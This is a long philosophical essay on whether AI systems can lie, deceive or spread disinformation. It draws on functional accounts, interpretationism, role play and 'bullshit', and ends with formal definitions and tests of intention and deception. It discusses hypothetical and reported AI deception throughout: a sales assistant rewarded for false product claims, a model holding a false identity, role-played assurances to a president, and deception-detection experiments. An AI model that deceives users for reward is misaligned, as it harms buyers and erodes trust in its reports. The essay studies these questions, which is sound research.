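The vaccine example is less clear than it looks because it leaves out how the AI learned to spread the claims. Suppose developers rewarded it whenever readers shared its posts, and readers shared the false ones because they believed them. Training would then have kept the behaviour because it misled people, much as web traffic sustains conspiracy theories. Simion denies a function on the grounds that nobody benefits, but Artiga and Paternotte don't require a benefit, and even Fallis allows an exception. He mentions one of the comedian Dave Chappelle's characters, a blind black man who doesn't know he is black and makes white supremacist speeches. The man believes what he says and ultimately gains nothing from it, but his audience's encouragement keeps him going. Raters can likewise reinforce a model's claims without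 the model gaining anything.

Suppose instead that the AI had just been trained on many anti-vaccine posts. Repeating them would lower its prediction loss whether or not anyone believed them. Misleading people would be an effect of its behaviour but would not explain that behaviour. Simion would then be right that the AI's behaviour lacks the function of misleading, but the posts might still have that function. Fallis says that a press secretary who innocently passes on a boss's lie is spreading disinformation because the boss meant to mislead, and a model that repeats propaganda is in a similar position.

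The counterexample must therefore involve an AI whose falsehoods are by-products of something else and don't come from anyone's propaganda. Such an AI is possible, but once we describe the case this way, it seems at least as natural to call the result a dangerous systematic error as to call it disinformation.

### Kept because it misled, or merely produced?

Text alone is weak evidence that a system meant to mislead. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) describes a program that flips two coins. One determines whether it writes that it will trade on insider information, and the other determines whether it writes that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it writes that it will make the trade and not admit it. Weighting the coins could make that outcome more common, but the program still wouldn't be choosing concealment for its effect on anyone.

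Shkolnikov distinguishes a falsehood that a model's learned probabilities happen to favour from one that the model favours because it would mislead. That distinction concerns what influences the model now, whereas having the function of misleading depends on what happened in training, so the two can differ. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of a dog that whines at the door. Its owner lets it out, thinking it needs the toilet, and the dog plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining leads to the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. The whining would then plausibly have the function of misleading, although the dog does not intend to mislead.

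The shopping assistant trained on customer satisfaction may resemble the dog, but the case is less clear because training made both its true and its false claims more frequent. If only true claims earned reward, the assistant might have learned a general habit of saying yes, even about products that lacked the feature. Its false claims would then be errors, like the monkey's. But if false claims also earned reward because buyers believed them, then training strengthened the habit of contradicting the product information because it misled people. Averages before and after training cannot fully separate these explanations, but a record of which answers earned reward would help.

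Case B is easier. If the invented conviction came from next-word prediction, nothing in that process favoured it because a reader might believe it.

### Does training give a model functions at all?

This reasoning assumes that training can confer functions roughly the way evolution does. Philosophers disagree about that, mostly when debating whether language models' internal states represent anything. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is a form of artificial selection, and that a configuration of parameters gets its function from its role in reducing the loss.

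An obvious objection is that gradient descent adjusts one network instead of choosing among many competing ones. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses a theory by the philosopher Nicholas Shea that avoids this problem by allowing learning from feedback to play the same role as natural selection. On this theory, an outcome counts as a success if earlier outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour. A rater's false belief could therefore be part of what counts as success for a chatbot, if such beliefs earned it the reward.

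Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, are more cautious about whether training is the right kind of selection. They distinguish a model's immediate function, predicting text, from broader functions it might achieve by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. Building on this work, *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) finds it hard to identify a function in pretraining that concerns the world rather than text. Later training on human feedback is a better candidate, because it trains models to match their answers to the facts. If that is right, pretraining gives a model the function of predicting text, not of informing or misleading. Human feedback could add the function of informing, but in the same way it could add the function of misleading when raters reward false answers they believe.

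A 2026 conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, argues that AI systems, as artefacts, get their functions from the people who design, deploy or use them, not from their training history. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict text. The parts of the network get their functions from what they contribute to that purpose, even if nobody understands them. Roman concrete, for example, lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form structures that resist cracking. The abstract argues that forming these structures was the minerals' function, although the Romans knew nothing about them.

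On this view, the invented conviction in case B is a malfunction. More surprisingly, if part of the network in case C contributes to sales by misleading buyers, then misleading buyers would seem to be that part's function, because the shop deployed the assistant to sell. This would be so even if the shopkeeper had never thought of it. The abstract is about representation and doesn't discuss deception, but its account seems to imply this result. So even if we reject functions that come from training, part of a network could still have the function of misleading people without anyone intending it.

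### The three cases under each definition

The content in all three cases can count as misinformation because it is false or misleading. The table shows whether it is also disinformation under each account, or deceptive if the account uses that word. The verdicts come from applying each account to the cases, not from the philosophers themselves.

| Account | A: the generated face | B: the invented record | C: the sales assistant |
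|---|---|---|---|
| Standard usage | Yes, because the profile's creator means to mislead | No | Only if somebody meant the assistant to mislead, or it meant to itself |
| Skyrms | Yes, if the creator regularly gains at other people's expense | No, because nobody systematically gains | Yes, if such claims regularly bring in sales |
| Fallis | Yes, by design | No, it is an accident | Yes, if the shop designed it to mislead or the claims persist because they mislead; no, if it was guessing |
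| Artiga and Paternotte | Yes, once somebody falls for it | No, it is an error | As for Fallis, but only if the buyer believes it |
| Simion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rambod and colleagues | Yes | No, it is "epistemic pollution" | Only if the claim serves a misleading function, such as a selling practice that exploits buyers' ignorance |

Almost all the answers for case A agree because a person supplies the intention. The generator's training against a discriminator doesn't change any of the answers. In case C, several answers depend on facts about the shop and the training that a buyer couldn't check.

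### What researchers call chatbot errors

Recent research mostly doesn't count ordinary chatbot errors as disinformation, even when its definitions don't mention intent. *New sources of inaccuracy?* opens with an example from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview cited as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. The paper reserves "disinformation" for intentional falsehoods. It arranges inaccuracies in a ring according to how much human agency they involve, with deliberate deception and badly written prompts on one side and hallucinations on the other. Falsehoods that result from well-meant efforts to adjust a model's values fall in between.

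*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) follows animal research in defining deception as a misrepresentation that can influence the recipient's behaviour, typically to the deceiver's benefit. The paper leaves out intent because researchers have not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. It still distinguishes hallucination from deception. The survey *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025) also separates the two, on the grounds that a system gains nothing when a user acts on a hallucination.

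Rambod and colleagues propose a compromise between Fallis and Simion, in which disinformation must both tend to increase ignorance and have the function of misleading people. They class the output of a language model acting on its own as epistemic pollution, which degrades the information environment but is not disinformation. If people use the model in a campaign that exploits ignorance, its output becomes disinformation.

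This seems right for case B but too hasty as a general rule. They argue that a model's history doesn't connect its falsehoods to human malice or to any systematic human advantage "beyond general aims such as efficiency or engagement". But engagement is an important exception, since attracting readers is what gives conspiracy theories a misleading function on Fallis's account. They also read Fallis as requiring a human misleading function, which would be strange because he uses squirrels as an example.

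### Error and malice

Rambod and colleagues object mainly that Simion's definition erases the difference between sabotage and honest communication that goes wrong. They cite studies in which some vaccine-sceptical parents became more convinced that vaccines cause autism after receiving accurate information about the safety of the MMR vaccine. If the information made those parents more ignorant, it seems to be disinformation by Simion's definition, even though the people who wrote it were trying to correct a falsehood. A careful statement from early in an epidemic could likewise become disinformation years later, when better evidence has made it misleading.

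The vaccine case is weaker than it looks, because Simion's formula concerns the probability that the available evidence supports, not how confident people feel. Accurate safety data improve the parents' evidence even if the parents become more suspicious. Simion's own example about rain is more damaging to the formula. If you truthfully tell me that it is raining, and I know that Mary dislikes rain, my evidence now makes it less likely that she is out for a walk. If she is in fact out for a walk, the formula implies that you have disinformed me about her. Simion accepts this and says only that it would be inappropriate to complain, because nobody was asking about Mary. That may explain why nobody would complain, but the formula still puts an accurate remark about the weather in the same category as a vaccine hoax.

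The functional accounts don't have this problem, since neither the remark about rain nor the vaccine information exists because it misleads. They distinguish error from deception reasonably well, but they don't separate malicious deception from deception without malice. A propagandist and a sincere conspiracy theorist both spread disinformation in Fallis's sense, and a sales assistant whose training rewarded false claims could do so too, even if nobody wanted the buyer to be misinformed.

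Whether that is a fault depends on what people use the word "disinformation" for. If they use it to accuse, there would sometimes be nobody to accuse. The word works better for finding causes, because it directs attention to whatever keeps the falsehood going. Fallis points out that a falsehood's function of misleading people can have two sources, which call for different evidence. One can look for an intention to mislead, or for someone who benefits when people are misled. For a trained model, the search for a beneficiary would include the reward data, and it could succeed even if nobody establishes what the model meant.

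## Is it coherent to say that a trained model has intentions?

It sounds odd to say that a trained model meant to mislead someone. Some people would rule it out at once because they think that saying a machine has intentions is a category mistake, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term for treating something as if it were a different kind of thing. For example, "The number seven is asleep" is a category mistake, and we can reject it without checking.

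Saying that a loss function intends to deceive is a category mistake. A loss function scores outputs, much as a marking scheme scores exam answers. It has no desires, and it never acts, so there is nothing for an intention to guide. People who talk this way usually mean that the developers wanted deception or that training favours it, and either could be true.

"The trained model intends to deceive" is different, because a running model receives a question, goes through a long series of internal states and produces an answer that depends on them. Intentions explain this kind of process in people, so the sentence makes sense even if it turns out to be false. It is almost certainly false for the face generator in case A. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* groups GAN generators with stick insects as "passive" deceivers, which look like something else without deciding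 to and cannot stop. Chatbots are harder to classify because what they write varies with the situation.

### Aims as good predictions

Interpretationism is the most generous view. As Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) defines it, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions roughly if and only if the hypothesis that it has them, and is rational, explains its behaviour well. People pass this test and apples don't. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the method the intentional stance: we treat a system as having beliefs and aims, work out what it ought to do given those, and predict that it will do it. (As *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) explains, "intentional" here is jargon for any mental state that is about something, so it covers beliefs and hopes as well as intentions.)

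A chess program shows why it can be useful to attribute beliefs and desires to a machine. Someone who has never read its code can predict that it will rescue its queen, because it "wants" to win and "knows" that the queen is under attack. Predicting the move from the electrical currents in the chip would take far longer, and it wouldn't reveal what the program has in common with other chess programs that run on quite different code.

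*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that beliefs and aims have to be ascribed together. When the assistant in case C says that the jacket is waterproof, it may aim to inform the buyer and believe what it says, or it may aim to sell and believe that this buyer wants a waterproof jacket. Its statement fits both explanations. Testing it with a buyer who finds waterproof jackets sweaty and hopes that this isn't one would help to distinguish them. An assistant that aimed to inform would still say that the jacket was waterproof, while one that aimed to sell would now deny it. The more such variations the sales aim predicts, the stronger the case for ascribing it.

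Lederman and Mahowald apply interpretationism to a puzzle about names. Language models make up new names for new things, and nobody's earlier usage gives those names a reference. This is hard to explain if a model is like a library or photocopier, which passes on what people wrote but adds no content, although that account can cover new sentences made of old words. Lederman and Mahowald find it easier to explain how the new names refer if models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They offer this as evidence only to people who have some confidence in interpretationism. Suppose you think interpretationism is 40% likely to be right, and that if it is right, the new names make it 30 percentage points more likely that models have intentions. If the names make no difference on any other theory, your confidence that models have intentions should rise by 12 points.

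*AI Wellbeing* (2025) goes further and concludes that every viable interpretationist theory predicts beliefs and desires in language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act. It also acknowledges the old difficulty that some versions of interpretationism seem to attribute beliefs and desires to thermometers, which is why some interpretationists require further background conditions. Another answer is that "the thermometer wants to show the right temperature" predicts nothing beyond "the mercury expands when it gets warmer". "The assistant wants to sell" would be more informative if it correctly predicted answers to questions that no simple rule covered.

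*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of ascribing agency to a system is at least good evidence that the agency is real. This seems a fair reply to the objection that a model's intentions are only a useful fiction, though someone who rejects the criterion has little reason to accept the argument.

### When the beliefs keep changing

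A more specific worry about chatbots is that their apparent beliefs and aims change with the prompt. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* says the crucial question for interpretationists is whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. It finds suggestive but not decisive evidence of rich plans of action in the way models play games, and it leaves open whether they have intentions.

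In one experiment in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, researchers told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini then maintained that it was Qwen, and the researchers found it very hard to change its answer without convincing evidence or prompts close to a jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's training). Asking Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. The researchers suspect that the first prompt really changed what the model believed about itself.

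If so, Gemini was mistaken rather than lying. If a nurse tells a patient with total amnesia that his name is Peter, he will tell visitors that his name is Peter. It would be strange to call him a liar or to conclude that he has no beliefs. A belief or an aim that lasts for only one conversation may still guide what a system does in that conversation.

The instability does undermine a common way of catching a model in a lie. Suppose someone asks the sales assistant's underlying model, in a separate chat, whether a jacket made of this fabric keeps out rain, and it says no. That answer doesn't show that the model "knew" the claim was false while it was selling, because the shop's instructions may have changed what it treated as true, as the prompt about Qwen apparently did.

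### Aims as causes

Behaviour may fit an aim perfectly by coincidence. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. For example, a driver who wants to frighten the cyclist behind him might brake hard only because a dog has run into the road. For Davidson, the reason a person acted on is the one that caused the act, and the driver's wish to frighten the cyclist didn't cause him to brake.

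Davidson is also usually counted as an interpretationist, so one can hold both that we should ascribe aims on the basis of behaviour and that an aim must help to cause the behaviour it explains. For a language model, the best candidates for such causes are activations, the temporary patterns of numbers that a network computes as it processes an input. The model's fixed parameters are more like standing dispositions.

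The clearest example of such a state is something like a belief. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. They then trained a much simpler program, called a probe, to predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The model played equally well after an opening move that the researchers had left out of its training, so it had not just memorised games. The paper also cites studies in which changing a model's internal states would change its output.

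This is evidence that a network can keep track of a situation and use the result. It isn't evidence of an aim, since a map of the board is useful whether you want to win or lose. To show that the sales assistant aims to mislead, researchers would need to find an internal state that represents an outcome, such as the buyer believing that the jacket is waterproof. Suppressing that state should make the assistant's answer accurate without damaging its understanding of the product sheet. Strengthening it should produce different false claims for different buyers, depending on what each would believe. If the assistant had information that the buyer had already seen the sheet, the state should stop making the false claim more likely, because the claim would no longer deceive the buyer. Anthropic's experiment with Claude Fable 5 was somewhat similar to the suppression test, but it targeted the aim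 of pleasing a grader.

Causation alone does not make an act intentional, as Davidson saw. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and realises that he could loosen his hold. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip. His wish caused the fall, but he did not drop the man intentionally. Similarly, a state in a network that represents a sale might make the word "waterproof" more probable only because the two often occur together in advertisements, not because saying it would help bring about the sale. The test with the buyer who has already seen the sheet is meant to detect this, but nobody has a general account of the "right way" for an aim to cause an act, even in people.

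Interpretationists can reasonably reply that we convict people of fraud without examining their brains. As *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* presents the intentional stance, it is irrelevant whether anything inside a system corresponds to its beliefs and desires. With people, though, we already have good reason to think that similar behaviour has similar causes. A chatbot trained on human writing can reproduce what a scheming person would write without having whatever makes people scheme, so its behaviour is weaker evidence of intent than the same behaviour in a person, and evidence about what causes the behaviour matters more.

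### Can a model say anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a sentence has a literal meaning only if whoever produces it has the right kind of intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes it's the animal, but everyone else can see it's a baseball bat. Her listeners take her to mean the baseball bat, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that she said something false. Her intention therefore helped determine what she said, even though another reading was more obvious. They extend the point to all words, because a string of letters means nothing by itself and a speaker has to follow one set of conventions rather than another. For example, "There is something in the boot" may be about footwear in Toronto and the trunk of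 a car in London.

If they are right, a chatbot can't make statements, so it can't lie or even make a false statement. The invented conviction in case B would be only a string of characters that readers mistake for an accusation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can acquire true beliefs from such strings. Presumably people can acquire false ones too, so the invented conviction could still harm the neighbour.

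The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen deny that meaning depends so heavily on the speaker. Suppose Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually did. If she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him. She can refer to him because she picked up the name from people who used it for him, and a language model also picks up its words from people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. In an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to an aardvark has not borrowed it. Mandelkern and Linzen think any such intention must be very slight. They have no clear argument that models have it, but they also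 see no clear argument that models can't have it.

The claim that models lack the necessary intentions is easier to challenge. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat is meant. This is true only at the first step. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains that each layer of the network then updates a word's list using the words before it, so "bat" soon has different lists in a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a model could at most intend to predict tokens, because training rewards only that. But inferring a model's aim directly from its training objective is unsafe even for an agent in a maze with red doors. Their own definition of an implicit intention requires only a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, and experiments can investigate whether models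 have such connections.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would not rule out deception. People can deceive without saying anything, for example by packing a suitcase so that others think they are about to travel. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* separates the question of meaning from the question of mind with the example of someone who recites French sentences without knowing French. If that person recited them to convince a border guard that he was French, he would clearly intend to deceive the guard, even though it would be debatable whether he meant anything by the sentences.

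Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, suggests asking whether a chatbot speaks for a reason. For example, people ask a question because they want to know something and believe that the hearer may be able to tell them. Frankish prefers this to asking whether chatbots understand what they write, because understanding is hard to measure. Many people understand "elm, ash, and beech trees" well enough to use the phrase but can't identify any of the trees. But interpretationists and Davidson were already trying to answer whether a chatbot has reasons for what it writes, so thinking about speech doesn't make the question easier.

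### Role play

Perhaps the intention belongs to a character that the model plays. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argued in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that a chatbot is best understood as playing a part. We can then say that the character believes, wants or lies without claiming that the underlying network does.

In a game of twenty questions, a chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers the user's questions and, when the user gives up, names something that fits its answers. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. So it apparently never settled on an object, although the character it was playing claimed to have one in mind. A person who did this would be cheating, but the chatbot is producing what a player would say.

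Sometimes there are signs that a model is treating a situation as fiction. In one scenario from MASK, a test of honesty, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the US president asks whether there has been a breach. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered as if it were contributing to a novel, and there was no real president to deceive. It began with "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight", and gave the president its word that the documents were secure. When the researchers asked who was most likely to have written prompts like these, it very often named an AI safety researcher. When they told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it almost always went back to being Gemini.

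Case C differs because the customer is real. Suppose a con man hires an actor to play a bank official and telephone a pensioner. If the actor believes the pensioner is another actor in a radio play, only the con man intends to deceive. If the actor knows the call is real, the actor intends to deceive too, despite playing a part. The shop in Case C may be in the con man's position.

The comparison with actors is less helpful when nobody wrote the lie into the part. An actor has aims apart from the character's, so an actor playing a villain will help the heroine to the exit if the theatre catches fire. It's unclear whether a language model has separate aims like these. If it does, one would expect it to drop the sales talk on learning that the buyer is real and is about to take the jacket up a mountain in a storm. If it keeps lying, and adjusts its lies to what this buyer will believe, then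 the salesman's aims are controlling what happens to a real person. The model would have no other aims to contrast with the salesman's, so saying that only the character intends to deceive would do little to show that the model doesn't.

### Bullshit

All these views concern whether a chatbot aims to mislead people about the facts, but it might have no aim that involves the facts. In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt contrasted liars, who try to lead people away from the truth, with bullshitters, who don't much care what the truth is. Bullshitters need not deceive anyone about the facts, but Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt as saying that a bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise". He seems to be telling us how things are when he is really doing something else, such as trying to sound well informed.

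Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied the idea of bullshit to ChatGPT in 2024 and divided it into two kinds. Soft bullshit is speech produced with indifference to its truth but without the intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda. Hard bullshit adds that intention. Only hard bullshit requires a speaker with aims, because they treat indifference as simply a lack of concern for truth. They argue that ChatGPT must produce at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to tell the truth. If it has some, its design suggests that it intends to produce convincing text, which is often true but need not be.

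"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues more tentatively that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit, which requires an intention to deceive the audience about what the speaker is up to. The paper argues that ChatGPT's function is to imitate human speech, that it got this function through a process much like artificial selection, and that we predict its behaviour better if we treat it as trying to pass for a normal conversational partner. It would then be deceiving us about what it is doing. But something can have a function without an intention. A moth's mottled wings serve to camouflage it, though the moth doesn't intend to hide. The argument also fits current products less well, because chatbots now usually present themselves as AI assistants and so aren't passing themselves off as human. They may still give readers the false impression that they have checked what they say.

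Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, doubts that even soft bullshit applies so easily to models, because indifference may itself be a state of mind and bullshitters have to say things. Wind in the trees doesn't say "shhh", and stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi" aren't greeting anyone, because neither has intentions. If models have no intentions either, calling them bullshitters is a category error. Fisher therefore defines a version that doesn't require a mind, "mindless bullshitting", as producing a claim in response to a factual question without first assessing whether the claim is true.

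In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond. Fisher knew of no such incident, but ChatGPT said it had happened at a garden party in the summer of 1992, and that photographers were delighted and Major was soaked but good-natured. When asked the same question a month later, it said there was no record of any such event, though other users could still get false stories from similar prompts. On Fisher's definition, a model that checks its answers against outside sources before giving them is no longer bullshitting, even if the sources are poor and the answer is wrong. Fisher also imagines a model that checks its answers and releases only the false ones, which would be closer to lying.

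Fisher's definition is useful because it turns a question about attitudes into one about procedures. The invented conviction in case B is mindless bullshit if nothing checked it. In case C, it would matter whether the assistant consulted the product sheet. Liang and colleagues' results also suggest that indifference comes in degrees, since their assistant's claims depended less on its information after training than before. This change would be hard to describe if every model were completely indifferent because it had no mind.

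Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) prefer to judge the output. According to Wyatt's *Output first*, they argue that it is misleading to call models wholly indifferent to truth when developers have tuned some of them for accuracy. They also argue that human bullshitters can care about the truth, whereas nobody knows whether models can. Finally, they object that Hicks, Humphries and Slater have to call everything a chatbot writes bullshit, including a perceptive report that helps an author improve a draft article.

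Wyatt therefore proposes that an assertion is bullshit if someone or something offers it as a contribution to an inquiry and it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. Under this definition, a list of five nonexistent articles is bullshit, but the perceptive report isn't. In an example Wyatt borrows from the philosopher Florian Cova, a waiter in Nice describes a dish as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence", and the customer who orders it receives sardines in oil. The description has some connection with the truth, but it doesn't help the customer choose his dinner.

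Because this account avoids any commitment about minds, it also covers honest mistakes. A careful librarian who mistakenly gives a reader the wrong shelf number has not furthered the reader's inquiry either, but few people would call that bullshit. Frankfurt's word was useful because it described how a speaker relates to the truth. If it describes only the quality of the output, it means much the same as "misinformation" and can't help us find out whether a model meant anything by what it produced.

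### What people call lying

One commenter on Language Log's post doubted that anyone had ever claimed that language models deliberately try to deceive. Another replied that complaints like "ChatGPT lied to me" appear regularly on Reddit. Experiments suggest that such complaints come naturally to people. In *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), the philosopher Markus Kneer gave people stories in which either a human or a robot misled someone. They were about as willing with the robot as with the human to ascribe an intention to deceive, call the statement a lie, and assign blame.

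In later work, people spread the blame more widely. For *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), Rosero and colleagues described several deceptive robots to about 500 people, including a cleaning robot that filmed a visitor without revealing that it had a camera. Participants rated the cleaning robot the most deceptive, but many held its developers or owner responsible.

These results count against the charge of category mistake. If ordinary speakers find "the robot lied" as easy to understand as "the man lied", the everyday concept of lying probably isn't restricted to humans. But the results don't establish that any particular robot has lied. The participants had only read a short story in which the robot's aims were easy to imagine, and nobody asked them to examine how it worked. Disapproval may also have swayed them, as it did the people in Knobe's experiments.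 The reader who described the Reddit users says they also accused Microsoft of lying when its image generator told people they had "too many open generations", which was a badly worded way of saying that they had reached their daily limit.

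## What do tests show about whether models mislead on purpose?

People's readiness to say that a robot lied doesn't tell us whether it did. To test whether a model misled someone on purpose, researchers need a definition of "on purpose" that predicts how a model that did so would behave differently from one that didn't.

### What if it were going to happen anyway?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as having intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have suited it at least as well had that outcome been certain to happen anyway. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, and she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow without her.

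The definition separates aims from side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

To apply this to a machine, we need a utility, a number for how good a result is for the agent, averaged over whatever it is uncertain about. The agent intended the outcome if

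utility of what it did ≤ utility of the alternative with the outcome held fixed

Suppose the sales assistant in case C gets 10 points for a sale and 1 point for an honest answer. The jacket isn't waterproof, and the buyer will buy it only if she believes it is.

| Assistant's answer | Her belief depends on the answer | She believes it's waterproof either way |
|---|---|---|
| "It's waterproof" | 10 | 10 |
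| "It isn't waterproof" | 1 | 11 |

In the last column, the buyer trusts a misleading label over anything the assistant tells her, so an honest assistant also makes the sale and scores 11. The assistant has no reason to lie when she will hold the false belief anyway, so producing that belief was its reason for lying. It didn't intend her to get wet, because even if she were certain to be soaked on Saturday whatever it told her, lying would still score 10 and telling the truth would score 1.

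The result is different when a model repeats a common misconception. Suppose the model's utility is just how probable a sentence is, and it scores the myth that red angers bulls at 0.6 and the correction at 0.2. These scores stay the same if the reader is certain to believe the myth whatever the model says. The model would still repeat the myth in that case, so it didn't repeat it in order to be believed.

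A GAN generator would pass this test for intending a high score from the discriminator only if we treated its training objective as its own utility, which means assuming that the finished network wants what training rewarded. Assigning 10 points to a sale makes the same assumption about the sales assistant, and the arithmetic can't justify it.

### Which reasons, and compared with what?

Agents often have several reasons for one act. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives the definition of intention that Ward and colleagues later adapted. In one example, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. If either were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so a test that considered one death at a time would imply that he intended neither. The definition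 therefore looks for the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason to act if they were all certain to happen anyway.

A sales assistant that gets 10 points for a sale and another 10 for a five-star rating is in Louis's position. It scores 20 by lying. If only the sale were guaranteed, telling the truth would score 11, so the assistant would still lie. If the sale and the rating were both guaranteed, telling the truth would score 21, so it would tell the truth. This means the assistant intended both the sale and the rating when it lied.

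The result also depends on which alternative we compare the action with. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man can take either of two jobs that pay $1,000, and he picks the one that will impress his girlfriend. If we compare his choice with not working, he intends to earn the money and to impress her. If we compare it with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money anyway.

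What someone intended also depends on how finely we divide up events. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man whose body stops it before it reaches five others. The person intended the man's death if the causal model treats the collision and the death as one event, but only the collision if it treats them as separate events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model in this way. In case C, an analyst whose diagram included the sale but left out the buyer's belief could find only that the assistant meant to sell.

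Ward and colleagues also corrected a flaw in the earlier definition, which treated an agent's best possible outcome as the intended one even if the agent had no influence over it. For example, a video app that gets credit for watch time does best when a user falls asleep with it running, so under the earlier definition the app intends people to watch only when they are asleep. Ward and colleagues require that the agent's choice affect the outcome, at least according to the agent's own model of the world.

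### From intending to deceiving

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) turns Ward's earlier definition of deception, which uses a similar notion of intention, into a check that a computer can run. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver doesn't believe it. The paper defines belief, like intention, by behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false.

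They illustrate it with a small war game. A defender is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. The defender chooses to defend or retreat. The attacker sees this choice and wants to attack only if the defender is weak. The defender gets 2 points if there is no attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. If the defender always defends, the attacker's best response is to attack only if it sees a retreat.

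A weak defender scores 2 if it defends, because the bluff prevents an attack. If it retreated honestly, the attacker would attack and the defender would score 1. If the attacker were certain to stay away, an honest retreat would score 3, so the weak defender defends in order to prevent the attack. The attacker acts as it would if it had seen that the defender was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that the defender was weak, so it falsely believes that the defender is strong. The defender defends whether it is strong or weak, so by this definition it doesn't believe that it is strong, and the bluff counts as deception.

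That last step makes the definition broader than the traditional one, because the deceiver only has to lack the belief that the claim is true. An AI sales assistant that called every jacket waterproof to win sales, regardless of the product sheet, would count as deceptive, although a philosopher might call this bullshitting rather than deception.

Sahbane and colleagues used the check during training to reject deceptive strategies, and their agents learned the best honest strategy in both games. A cruder method, which removed the agent's influence over the other player during training, also worked in the war game. It failed in the other game because the agent could score only by influencing its partner, so without that influence it had nothing to learn. Both games are tiny, and the check has to go through every possible situation, which would be infeasible for a chatbot.

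### Watching for a change of behaviour

Nobody can look up a chatbot's utility, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition, in which an experimenter fixes an outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that acts optimally however its surroundings change and switches strategy only when it gains by switching.

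Researchers tested for intention in a video-game agent that had learned to run right instead of collecting a coin. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent didn't change course and ran on to the end of the level, so getting the coin can't have been a sufficient reason for running right. An agent trained with coins in many different places did change course, which suggests that it was trying to get the coin.

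They also tried the test on GPT-4. With the goal of making a user say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit for breakfast. When the user had already suggested a banana, it agreed. When the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting. So GPT-4 intended to make the user say "banana", not "apple".

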